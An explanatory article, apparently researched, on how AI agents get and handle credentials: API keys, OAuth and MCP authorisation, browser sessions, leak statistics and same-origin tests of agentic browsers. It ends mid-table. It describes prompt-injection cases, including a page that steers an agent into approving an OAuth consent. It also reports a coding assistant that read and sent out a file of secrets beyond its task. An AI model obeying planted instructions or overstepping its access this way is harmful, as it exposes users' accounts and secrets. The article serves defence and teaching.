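# Credential handling for AI agents: API keys, browser sessions and the access they grant

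## What does an AI agent receive when it is given a credential?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop inside ordinary software that lets the model call tools and act on the results. To work in a person's accounts, for instance to read their mail or change their calendar, the agent needs a credential. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof of who is asking, such as a password, a key, a token or the cookie that keeps a browser signed in. Credential handling means getting that secret to where the agent's work requires it, keeping it out of other places, and deciding how much access it should grant. Programs have held credentials for people for decades, but in an agent, a language model chooses the next action, partly based on text that strangers may have written.

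Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's project meeting to Friday at ten and tell the four invitees. The agent can do this in two ways.

Many calendar services offer an application programming interface (API), a set of addresses where a program can send structured requests and get structured answers. To move a meeting, the agent's software sends one request for Thursday's events and another that names the meeting and gives its new start time. If the calendar does not notify the attendees automatically, the software sends another request to message them. Every request carries a token that the user granted earlier, which the service checks.

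The other way is through a browser. The agent opens the calendar's website in a window where the user has already signed in. The software passes the model a screenshot or the text of the page, the model picks out the meeting, and the software clicks on it, types the new time and presses the button that sends the update. The browser attaches the user's session cookie to each request, so the website treats the clicks as the user's own.

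An agent can schedule a Friday meeting with either a token or a signed-in browser. The token may give it access only to the calendar, while the browser usually lets it reach whatever the user could reach from that page, often including the account's settings and the mailbox.

### The agent loop and where a secret can sit

In both cases, the model acts on the calendar only through other software. *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains the process. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema that formally describes the tool's inputs. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request, such as the name of a "move event" tool with an event number and a time. The surrounding software runs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which then requests another tool or writes its final answer. OpenAI's *Function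 calling* describes the same cycle in five steps, so the design is not unique to Anthropic.

Browser control follows the same loop. Anthropic publishes the schema for a browser tool, and the developer's software does the clicking. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, but software outside the model still executes the request. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey of 128 papers, divides tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something, and moving a meeting requires both kinds.

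A tool can use a secret that the model cannot read, because the model receives only the tool's schema and result, not its code. That code can fetch the token from storage, attach it to the request and return a one-line confirmation, for example that a meeting has moved. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values that the software already has, such as an order number that the code can pass along itself. The advice is meant to reduce the model's work, but it can also apply to keys.

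The secret stays hidden only while it is kept out of the context, which is all the text and images the model can read at a given step. It can easily end up there by accident. A user might paste a key into the chat, or an error message might repeat the key after a failed request. A developer might also write a key into a tool's description, which OpenAI's system inserts into the model's instructions with the rest of the tool's definition. Each new round of the loop then resends the earlier messages, including any key they contain.

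Copies of such a key can collect in conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, code that the agent writes, and error reports, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for Corvic AI and were evaluating its product for keeping keys away from models, so they have an interest in the danger looking large. How many of these places matter depends on the system. An agent without long-term memory, for example, has no memory store to leak from.

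### Who is asking, and what they may do

A service checks both who is making a request (authentication) and what that party may do (authorisation), two checks that people often confuse. They produce different errors under OAuth, the standard that lets a user give a program access to an account at another service without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) assigns error 401 to a token that has expired or is otherwise invalid, and error 403 to a valid token that lacks permission for the request. Error 401 is officially named "Unauthorized", although it indicates a failure of authentication. An agent whose token only allows it to read a calendar could list Thursday's events but would get a 403 if it tried to move one.

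Anyone who presents a user's password is treated as that user and can do more or less everything the user can do. This is convenient for a person signing in to their own account, but it becomes a problem when they want a program to do just one job for them.

Websites ran into that problem in the 2000s. A site that wanted to import a new member's contacts would ask for the member's Gmail address and password, then sign in as that person. Messina (2007), who was working on OAuth, explained in *Announcing OAuth 1.0 Public Draft 1* that developers did this because Google, AOL, Yahoo and Flickr each had their own scheme for letting outside programs in, a small developer could not support them all, and asking for the password worked everywhere. Messina objected that the practice taught people to type their password into any box that looked like a Gmail login. Users also could not shut out one site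 without changing their password, which shut out all the others as well.

Willison, in *7 posts tagged “passwordantipattern”*, recorded in January 2009 that a site called Twply had gathered more than 800 Twitter usernames and passwords and had promptly been sold to the highest bidder at auction. A few weeks earlier, he had complained that even Google was asking for his Twitter password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the main OAuth 2.0 standard, objects that each outside program given a user's password had to store it for later use, typically in readable form, and that a break-in at any one of them exposed the password and everything it protected.

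The photo-sharing site Flickr already had a better system, which gave each outside program a separate token. Users could choose how much access each token carried and cancel one without affecting the others. OAuth turned this approach into a common standard. Messina compared it to a valet key, which lets an attendant park the car but not open the boot. He thought the technical idea was easier than getting rival companies to adopt the same design.

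Hardt illustrates the later version with a printing service that needs a customer's photos. The customer signs in through a server the photo site trusts and approves the request. The printing service then receives its own token and never sees the password. The 2012 standard still allowed a highly trusted program, such as part of a device's operating system, to take the password once and exchange it for a token.

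### The credentials an agent may hold

An API key is simpler than an OAuth token. It is a fixed string that a service issues to a program, usually from a settings page, and it tends to work until someone deletes it. Only some services let the user restrict what a key can do.

OAuth uses an access token and, if the service issues one, a refresh token. The program sends the access token with each request. This token represents specific permissions, called scopes, for a set period. When it expires, the program can use the refresh token to get another. The program sends the refresh token only to the server that issues tokens, never to the service it is accessing, such as a calendar.

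A session cookie is a small piece of data that a website gives the browser after the user signs in. The browser sends it back with every later request to that site, which lets the site link those requests to the signed-in user.

| Credential | Who issues it | How long it lasts | Can the user limit it? | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The user chooses it, or the service assigns it | Until someone changes it | No | Change it, which cuts off every program that uses it |
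| API key | The service | Often until someone deletes it; some services set an expiry date | On some services | Delete the key |
| OAuth access token | The service's authorisation server, with the user's approval | Usually minutes or hours | Yes, by scope, as far as the service offers suitable scopes | Withdraw the program's access, or wait for the token to expire |
| OAuth refresh token | The same server, at its discretion | Usually much longer than an access token | Yes, it cannot widen what the user approved | Withdraw the program's access |
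| Session cookie | The website, after sign-in | From minutes to months, as the site decides | Rarely | Sign out, or end all sessions in the account's settings |

The short life of an access token gives less protection than the table might suggest. Jones and Hardt's sample response contains an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds and a refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens. Anyone who copies the whole response may therefore keep access long after the hour is up, unless the issuing server also requires the requesting program to prove its identity.

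### Why a copy works as well as the original

Most of these credentials work for anyone who holds them, which makes leaks serious. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can, without having to prove possession of a cryptographic key or anything else. The program adds a line to its request with the word "Bearer" and then the token. The service checks whether the token is valid, but not whether the sender is the program it issued the token to.

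The term "bearer token" comes from OAuth, but passwords, ordinary API keys and session cookies work in much the same way. Some services add checks, such as a code sent to the user's phone or an alert when a session is used from another country. Without these, someone who steals the credential can use it without access to the user's computer or the agent, and the service's records may show nothing unusual.

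The precautions in the 2012 document are mostly meant to avoid leaving the string where others could find it. Programs must encrypt the connection. They should not put tokens in web addresses, because browsers keep addresses in their history and servers write them to logs. Servers should issue tokens that last an hour or less and that only the intended service will accept. The document predates language-model agents, but its reasoning about histories and logs also applies to an agent's context and the transcripts its software saves.

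### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Besides the familiar thief with a copied token, agents face attackers who neither have the token nor need it.

Prompt injection is text, planted in material the agent reads, that the model treats as instructions. Kim and colleagues call it indirect when the attacker writes into a web page or document that the agent later retrieves, and direct when the attacker controls part of the agent's user input. They consider agents that browse the web especially exposed because these agents read arbitrary pages from people the user has never heard of. As a harmless example, a recipe page might include a line in small print telling any AI system to end its summary with a rhyme about onions. A user who asks for a summary of the recipe gets the rhyme too, because the model received the request and the planted line as text in the same context and followed both.

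A confused deputy is a program with authority of its own that is misused by someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

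Hardy found no faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. Blocking that one file name would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and more would be added. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to give the program a "capability", a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user could then pass on only the access they already had.

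An innocent request can turn an agent that answers mail into a confused deputy. Suppose a colleague who cannot see the user's calendar writes to ask which film the user is seeing on Friday, and the agent looks it up and replies. The colleague has read a calendar entry through the agent's access, though nobody planted a hidden instruction or stole anything. The onion rhyme is the reverse case, an injected instruction that uses no special authority. The serious attacks on agents combine the two, with planted text steering an agent that holds somebody's credential.

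### Theft and misuse

The meeting errand can fail in two ways. In the first, the calendar token leaks, perhaps because the user pasted it into the chat and a log kept a copy. A stranger can then read the calendar from another computer, long after the agent has finished, until the token expires or the user revokes it. In the second, the token does not leak and the model never sees it, but a line in one of the invitations leads the agent to cancel every meeting on Friday. The service carries out the requests because they are valid and come with a valid token. Misuse can also happen without an outsider, if the model misreads the request and moves the wrong meeting.

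One failure can lead to the other. An agent that can read its own key may follow a planted instruction to send it to someone. Hiding the key from the model prevents this, but it doesn't prevent the cancelled meetings.

Kenney and colleagues concede that their own product does much less about excessive permissions than about exposed secrets. They scored eight threats before and after adding it, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connection with more permissions than it needs fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but a company has little reason to understate what its product achieves. They explain that moving a token into a vault doesn't change its permissions, so a token that could delete the user's calendar before can still delete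 it.

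## How does an agent connect through an API, and where does the secret end up?

An API request needs a credential, so someone has to put one where the agent's software can find it. The user can paste an API key into the chat, save it in a file or setting on the computer where the agent runs, or sign in through an OAuth connector and leave the token with the company that provides the agent. A pasted key is the most exposed because the model reads it immediately, while the model doesn't need to see a connector's token.

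### A key pasted into the chat

If a user pastes a calendar API key into the conversation and asks the agent to move Thursday's meeting, the software sends the whole message to the model. The model copies the key into its tool request, and the software passes the request to the calendar. The conversation now contains the key twice, and if the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider has also received it. Deleting the message from the chat window may not delete what the software has saved.

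Some tools are built to receive keys this way, and many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as "move event", and an MCP client is the part of the agent's software that calls them. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes a wrapper called Superargs that lets users type a server's keys into the chat and relies on the model to pass them along.

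In April 2025, the consultancy found that Cursor and Windsurf, two code editors with built-in agents, saved their conversation logs in files that every user and program on the computer could read. Malware with no special privileges could have taken a key pasted into a conversation from those files. A malicious MCP server connected to the same agent could also have stolen the key from the conversation history. Either product may have changed since.

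### A key in a file or an environment variable

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program when the program starts. Developers often keep them in a text file, commonly called .env, which the program loads at launch. The Japanese technology site @IT describes a typical case in which an engineer puts the keys for a stock system, a customer database and an email service into one .env file and has the agent load it. The agent can then check stock, look up a customer and draft a reply.

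Storing the key in a settings file is safer than pasting it into the chat, provided that the tool's code reads the key and the model sees only the result. The key is still on the disk as plain text, however. Trail of Bits found that on macOS, Anthropic's desktop application, Claude Desktop, kept its MCP settings, including any keys, in a file that any user of the machine could read. A community-built server for the design tool Figma accepted the user's token through the chat, then saved it to a file that other users could read and, on some machines, change. An attacker could have replaced the token with their own, so that the victim's designs were saved to the attacker's account. For services that do not support OAuth, Trail of Bits recommends the encrypted credential storage that Windows and macOS provide.

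The protection also depends on the agent's other tools. A calendar assistant that can only move events cannot open the .env file, but a coding agent can usually read any file in the project and run commands, so it can read the keys as easily as the code.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes one such case, which the security company NordLayer found. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file containing an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service. The file also held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an external AI service. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project without the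 file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. The model then wrote that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

NordLayer detected this with its own monitoring product, so it has an interest in publicising the case. TechRadar names neither the employer nor the assistant, and reports no sign that anyone abused the passwords. Still, no unusual fault is needed to explain what happened. A model on a remote server can read a file only if the software sends the contents there. The review needed one token, and the assistant fetched it by reading a file full of others. A short script that extracted the GitLab token and used it without printing it would have kept all the secrets out of the conversation.

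### An OAuth connector

With an OAuth connector, the user presses a "connect" button and approves access on the calendar company's own website. The program asking for access is called the client. Here it is the connector, which the agent's provider runs. The authorisation server is the part of the calendar company's system that signs users in and issues tokens. The exchange then goes as follows:

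1. The connector generates a long random string, called the code verifier, and keeps it. It opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser. The web address contains the connector's ID, the scopes it wants, a return address and a hash of the verifier. A hash is a fingerprint that is easy to compute from the original and impractical to reverse.
2. The user signs in on that page and sees a consent screen that names the connector and the requested access. The password goes only to the calendar company.
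3. If the user approves, the authorisation server sends the browser to the return address with an authorisation code, which works once and expires quickly.
4. The connector sends the code and the original verifier directly to the authorisation server. The server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the hash it received earlier.
5. If they match, the server issues an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token. The connector stores both.
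6. The connector attaches the access token to each calendar request and renews it with the refresh token.

Only the code passes through the browser. The tokens travel directly between the two companies, which keeps them out of the browser's history. The verifier protects the code. The hash sent at the start is usually BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier)), where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and BASE64URL encodes its output in characters that are safe in a web address. Someone who copies both the hash and the code from the browser still cannot work out the verifier, and the server will not issue a token without it.

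| Item | Who holds it | What someone could do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The user, who gives it only to the calendar company | Sign in as the user |
| Authorisation code | The connector, which receives it through the browser | Nothing without the verifier |
| Code verifier | The connector | Nothing without the matching code |
| Access token | The connector, which shows it to the calendar with each request | Use the approved access until the token expires |
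| Refresh token | The connector, which shows it only to the authorisation server | Get new access tokens, unless the server also checks who is asking |

The model does not appear in the table, because the connector adds the token after the model has made its request.

This arrangement leaves one company holding tokens for many people. GitGuardian sells software for finding leaked secrets, and its annual report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), describes a flaw its researchers found in Smithery, a service that hosts MCP servers for other people. The flaw exposed an internal token with far too much access. An attacker could have used it to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers, however carefully those customers had handled them.

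### How MCP applies OAuth

MCP uses the same exchange for servers that an agent reaches over the web. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the rules in its revision of 28 July 2026. WorkOS, a developer platform company, described that revision as current in September in its explainer *What is MCP authorization?* (2026). Authorisation is optional. Servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate with the client through standard input and output should not use this exchange. They should take their credentials from the environment instead, so a local server's secrets can still be kept in a .env file.

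For a web-based server, the client may first send a request without a token. The server returns a 401 error with the location of a description that identifies its authorisation server. The response should also list the scopes the request needs, so that the client does not ask for more. The client then opens the consent screen and exchanges the code for a token, as the calendar connector did.

MCP also requires the client to name the MCP server it wants to use, both when it asks for the user's approval and when it exchanges the code for a token. The server must check that the token is meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other. Without these rules, a user who connected an untrustworthy recipe server might give it a token that also worked for their calendar.

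An MCP server that fetches its data from another company's API cannot forward the client's token there, so it needs a separate credential, which could be a fixed key in the server's settings. A user can therefore go through a proper consent screen and still depend on a long-lived key they never see.

The July revision also added a check to the exchange for clients that deal with several authorisation servers (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Such clients are common because a single deployment can span several services and organisations (Tabata, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, 2026). A client like this might be tricked into sending a code from a legitimate authorisation server to a malicious one. To prevent this, the client records the authorisation server's identity before it opens the browser. The server should return its identity with the code, and the client must compare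 the two identities before it sends the code anywhere.

The check has a gap because a client must reject a missing identity only if the server has announced that it supplies one. Without that announcement, the client continues. According to the specification, a later revision is expected to make the identity compulsory.

Clients must also store their identifying credentials separately for each authorisation server and never reuse them at another. The older method of automatic client registration is deprecated. In the preferred replacement, a client publishes a description of itself at a web address and uses that address as its ID.

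If a task later needs more access, the server returns a 403 error that lists the missing scopes, and the client requests those along with the ones it requested before. This avoids repeated consent screens, but it also tends to add permissions to a connection over time.

### Where copies of a readable key collect

Once a model has read a key, ordinary software features can carry copies well beyond the conversation. An agent with long-term memory may load the key again weeks later, and someone may paste an error message or script containing the key into a bug report. Kim and colleagues, who have no product to sell, count tool outputs and logs among the ways agents leak personal data, and identify memory that lasts across sessions as a further risk.

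The most public copies of the secret end up in commits. A commit is a saved set of changes in Git, the tool most programmers use to track versions of their code. GitHub hosts Git projects, called repositories, and anyone can read the public ones.

Approving an agent's command can save a secret to a file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it runs a command, and the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, Claude Code then saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. Apiiro, a company that sells application security software, found public copies of this file in 103,617 repositories. About 2 per cent of those repositories exposed a total of 2,539 secrets, including a production database password and a cloud key with administrator rights.

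Claude Code sets Git to ignore the file, but only on the user's own machine. The setting is not copied with the project to other computers, and it has no effect on a file that someone has already committed. Apiiro found that Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories. Secret scanners often missed these leaks, because a password typed into a command can look like any other word.

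Deleting a key in a later commit does not remove it from the project's history. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article by GitGuardian in Help Net Security, describes a test in which researchers hid nine credentials in a simulated repository and had an agent examine it. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a cloud key that the next commit had deleted.

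Copies of secrets accumulate on developers' machines even without an agent. GitGuardian analysed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had stolen from 6,943 machines, more than half of them automated build servers. Each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine. These figures exclude anything agents had stored in their memory folders, which the malware did not reach.

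### How common are leaked and long-lived keys?

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34 per cent more than in 2024. It uses pattern matching to find keys with a recognisable format, and machine learning to find passwords and other secrets without one. For this count, it improved its filter against false alarms and rescanned data back to 2021 to make the yearly figures comparable.

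The total is not a count of working keys, and most of it has no known connection to agents. Public commits grew by 43 per cent over the same period, to 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. About 1.28 million of the secrets belonged to AI services. Commits that Claude Code co-authored accounted for 0.9 per cent of all leaks.

GitGuardian puts the year's leak rate for public commits that name Claude as co-author at 3.2 per cent, against 1.5 per cent for all public commits. It identified the Claude commits by the co-author line, so it would have missed any from which users had removed that line.

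The difference does not show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. From April, its commits averaged about twice as many lines as others, so the two leak rates may have been roughly equal per line of code. GitGuardian did not match the commits by size, type of project or the programmer's experience. People building a quick prototype may be more likely to use a coding agent and less careful with their keys. GitGuardian stresses that the developer controls the commit and can ignore the agent's warnings.

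The gap had also closed by December, when Claude Code's rate was 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, down from a peak of 31 in August and about the same as for commits by people alone. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but it cannot separate the effect of a better model from that of better habits around it. Its figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the yearly average it reports, 3.2 per cent, is higher than the peak monthly rate of 3.1 per cent. "About double" is therefore best treated as a rough figure for 2025.

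Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* attributes the higher rate to faster programming and poor authentication design, not to one assistant being uniquely careless. This explanation is plausible, but GitGuardian's comparison cannot confirm it.

Secrets leak partly because setup guides for popular MCP servers often show the user's key written directly into a configuration file, which people then commit with the rest of the project. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of them worked when it checked.

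In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) examined which credentials MCP servers ask for. He works for Astrix, which sells software for managing the credentials of programs and agents. His team downloaded the README files (introductory documentation) from 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify them. The classification showed that 53 per cent of servers relied on API keys or personal access tokens, which users create in a service's settings and which work much like API keys. Only 8.5 per cent used OAuth. Of the servers that used API keys, 79 per cent took them from environment variables.

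These percentages are uncertain. About 30 per cent of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers, so the survey covers fewer than the 5,200 in its title. The language model read the documentation, not the code, and could not identify the type of credential needed for 26.4 per cent of servers. Skverer calls the keys long-lived because keys of this type usually are; his team did not check their expiry dates. The sample favoured popular open-source projects, so it is weak evidence about servers that companies run for their own customers, which may use OAuth more often. The survey also predates the July 2026 revision of MCP.

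Even so, the gap between 53 per cent for fixed keys and 8.5 per cent for OAuth is wide enough that fixed keys would still be more common if every unclassified server used OAuth. Astrix released the survey with a free tool that fetches a server's key from a vault when the server starts. Skverer concedes that the tool does not change how long the key lasts or how much access it grants.

### How quickly do attackers use a leaked key?

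On 5 November 2026, Microsoft published a case in which an attacker's agent searched GitHub for exposed credentials, found one that worked and began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a storage service for passwords and keys. This took five minutes. The credential was an application's client secret, which let the agent sign in as that application rather than as a person. Help Net Security reports that when some of the agent's requests failed, it corrected them about 28 seconds later without human help.

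According to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026), the five minutes come from one observed case and are not an average. The count began when the agent started searching, not when the secret became public. The case therefore shows how little time remains once an attacker starts looking, but not that attackers find every new leak within minutes.

Help Net Security places the case in a campaign that used ARTEX, an open-source program in which agents test a network's defences, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed the case only to agentic software in general. Other reports also describe fast intrusions, though their timings cover different stages of an attack. Google's researchers saw attackers go from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple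 in three months* (2026). The FBI reported that some intrusions using ARTEX took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access.

Owners are often much slower. More than 64 per cent of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. GitGuardian thinks many organisations leave leaked keys alone because replacing one can break every program that depends on it. A short-lived token would have expired on its own.

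GitHub advises owners to replace an exposed credential immediately, because deleting the file doesn't remove copies that others have already made. The owner then needs to check the access logs, since an intruder may have used the old key to create a new one.

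## How does an agent use websites through a browser, and what does the login session allow?

If the browser is already signed in to the calendar, the agent can start at once and do whatever that session allows. Browser access doesn't require the user to create a key or approve scopes.

### How the agent reads and operates a page

At each step of the agent's loop, the model can receive the current page as a screenshot, plain text or an accessibility tree. The tree is an outline of the page that gives each button, link and text box its own identifier. To move Thursday's meeting, the model might read that element 14 is the "Save" button and tell the software to click it. With only a screenshot, it has to find the button in the picture and give its position. An agentic browser is a browser or browser extension in which an agent reads pages, clicks and types for the user. Most use the tree, according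 to *Claude in Chrome*, an analysis of Anthropic's browser extension of the same name by the security company Zenity Labs. The extension has a separate tool for each of the three forms.

A screenshot shows only what is on the screen when it is taken. The page's underlying structure, called the document object model, also contains text further down the page, text the page hides, and the actual characters in a password box that displays dots.

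None of the three forms normally includes the session cookie. The browser attaches it to each request after the model has chosen an action, much as a connector attaches its token, so the model can act in the account without reading the credential. The page's content does reach the model, so if a settings page displays a new API key, that key enters the context. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, a guide to its Codex agent in Chrome, says that OpenAI stores page text and screenshots once they become part of the context. OpenAI advises against using secrets in browser tasks unless the task requires them and the user is there to review each prompt.

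Tools meant for web developers can expose credentials to the model. Zenity Labs found that Claude in Chrome could list the requests a tab had made, read a page's debugging messages and run its own JavaScript. Zenity warns that the list of requests could expose OAuth tokens and session identifiers. However, the list omits message bodies and headers, which is where cookies are sent. A credential would therefore appear in the list only if the site had put it in a web address, which the 2012 OAuth document on bearer tokens advises against. The JavaScript tool is harder to contain because a script can read all of the site's cookies except those the site has blocked scripts from reading.

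### Where the browser runs and who keeps the cookies

OpenAI offers three kinds of browser access, which differ mainly in where the cookies are.

The Chrome extension works in the user's own Chrome profile, with its cookies, open tabs and signed-in accounts. OpenAI recommends it for sites such as Gmail and Salesforce and for a company's internal tools. Claude in Chrome works the same way, and Zenity found no setting to make it browse signed out.

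The ChatGPT desktop app also has its own browser. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that it runs on the user's computer but does not use their Chrome profile. The user signs in to websites separately there, and can choose to sign in only to the sites the agent needs.

OpenAI runs the third browser, the cloud browser, on a remote computer, where it can continue a task in the background. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that the browser does not use accounts already signed in on the user's device. It could not sign in to websites at all until August 2026, according to Notebookcheck, a technology site. The agent now stops at a login page and shows the user a form, and OpenAI says that the password goes directly from the form to the remote browser. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that OpenAI saves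 the resulting cookies, but not the username and password.

| Browser | Where the session cookies are | Which accounts the agent can use at the start |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own Chrome, through an extension | In the user's Chrome profile, on the user's computer | All those where the user is signed in |
| The desktop app's built-in browser | In the app's own browser data, on the user's computer | None, until the user signs in there |
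| The cloud browser | In a remote browser that OpenAI runs | None, until the user signs in there |

Saving only cookies is safer than saving the password, because the user can end the session without changing the password. But the cookies still give access to the account while they are valid, and a cloud session may stay active for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI advises users to treat cookie and session files as sensitive data.

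A separate browser limits which accounts the agent can reach, but not what it can do in them. If someone signs in to their mail there, the agent gets a full mail session, just as it would in Chrome.

### What a session allows that a token may not

A session usually has no list of permissions, unlike an OAuth token, which has scopes. The website looks up what the user may do and lets the browser do all of it, because the site is designed on the assumption that a person is choosing each step.

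This normally includes the account settings. Depending on the site, an agent asked to move a meeting could also share the whole calendar, set up mail forwarding, change the recovery address or create an API key. Some sites ask for the password or a code again before such a change, and this check may be the only limit within a session.

An agent can also use a session to create new access. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise an update about billing exports. An attacker has planted instructions on the page for the agent to go to another service's consent page, where the user is signed in, and choose the positive option. If the agent follows them, a connector gets access that the user never mentioned. Signing out of the website afterwards may not cancel this access, since the connector can hold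 its own token.

The website has little chance of noticing. As Zenity points out, it cannot tell the agent's actions from those of the signed-in user.

Companies that make agents add their own controls, but these mostly apply to whole websites. By default, Codex asks before using a new host, and the user can allow the host for one chat, always allow it or decline. The user can't use this setting to let Codex read messages on a mail site but not send them. Chrome's permission for the extension is even broader and can cover reading and changing all the user's data on all websites.

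Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* requires Claude to ask before it grants an authorisation or enters potentially sensitive information, and prohibits it from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting messages. These rules restrict the agent but not the login session, so a shop where the user is logged in would still accept an order if Claude placed one.

An API credential may allow as much as a browser session, or more, if the key is unrestricted or the service offers only broad scopes. The advantage of the API is that the service can enforce any limit it has defined, whatever the model tries to do.

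### Why people use the browser anyway

Many websites have no API that ordinary users can access. A dentist's booking system, for example, may exist only as a website. Other sites have an API that lacks the function the task needs. A company may also charge for its API, or an employer may not have approved the connector. In these cases, the agent can use a browser to open the same pages that people use.

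The signed-in browser is one of several tools that OpenAI's software can use. Codex uses a plugin when a dedicated integration exists and Chrome when it needs the user's session. Some websites now offer "site tools", which are functions an agent can call directly from a page. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, these are available only in the app's built-in browser, and a site that supports them may not have one for every task. ChatGPT may then use ordinary browsing instead.

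An API is probably more reliable than a browser when it covers the task. It returns a confirmation or an error code that software can check, while a browser agent has to judge from the page whether the meeting moved. An agent that could use a page may also fail after the page is redesigned. OpenAI warns that websites may block automated access by its cloud browser, and that the user may have to complete the last step. These points do not establish how large the difference in reliability is, and they may matter little on a simple page.

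### What the same-origin policy protects

A browser often has a bank, a mailbox and several unfamiliar websites open at once. The same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995, stops the unfamiliar sites from reading the bank and mailbox pages.

An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port that identifies a website to the browser. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write it for a page w as

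o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w)).

A page's origin consists of its scheme (usually HTTP or its encrypted form, HTTPS), its host (the site's name) and its port (a number usually left out of the address). A script on one page may read data from another only if all three match exactly. The encrypted and unencrypted versions of a page therefore have different origins, as do a site's addresses with and without "www".

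The rule also applies within a page. A website can embed a page from another site in a frame called an iframe, which is how many advertisements work. A webmail user sees one page, but scripts in an advertisement's iframe cannot read the email around it.

A user can carry data across these boundaries, for instance by copying an account number from a bank's website into a form on another site. The browser allows this because the user chose to do it. An agent that reads the bank's page keeps the account number in its context and can type it into another site several steps later, without anyone having chosen to transfer it. The browser's usual check does not apply because no script has crossed from one origin to the other.

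*Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, describes a similar problem with the way browsers run different websites in separate processes. Agents often have to work across that separation to do their job.

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents. Wang and colleagues built a version that asks the user before an agent writes data from one origin into another. *SPIDES* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, objects that origins are a poor guide to harm, because users want many transfers between sites and harmful transfers can happen within a single site. For example, a planted message on a social network can tell the agent to copy the user's private recovery email into their public profile. The policy would allow this because both pages have the same origin.

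### The University of Washington tests

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how far seven products let an agent cross these boundaries (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). The products were Brave Leo AI, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets it operate websites.

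The two researchers used the latest stable versions on macOS with some permissive settings. Atlas in Agent Mode could use the user's cookies, and Claude could act without asking for approval each time. The results therefore show how these products behaved when the user gave them considerable freedom.

The test pages contained short statements about which animals a fictional Alice liked. One page's main text listed cats, and a frame embedded in the page, sometimes from the same origin and sometimes from another, listed horses. The researchers asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. Other animals appeared in background tabs, in hidden text, below the visible part of the page, or only when the browser sent a particular cookie.

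Another page had an ordinary text box and a password box. The researchers typed a word into each and asked the agent what they had entered. They also asked it to fill in the boxes, first directly and then by telling it to take any actions the page specified.

| Product | Read a frame from another origin | Read a password shown as dots | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page instructed it |
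|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | No | With permission | With permission |
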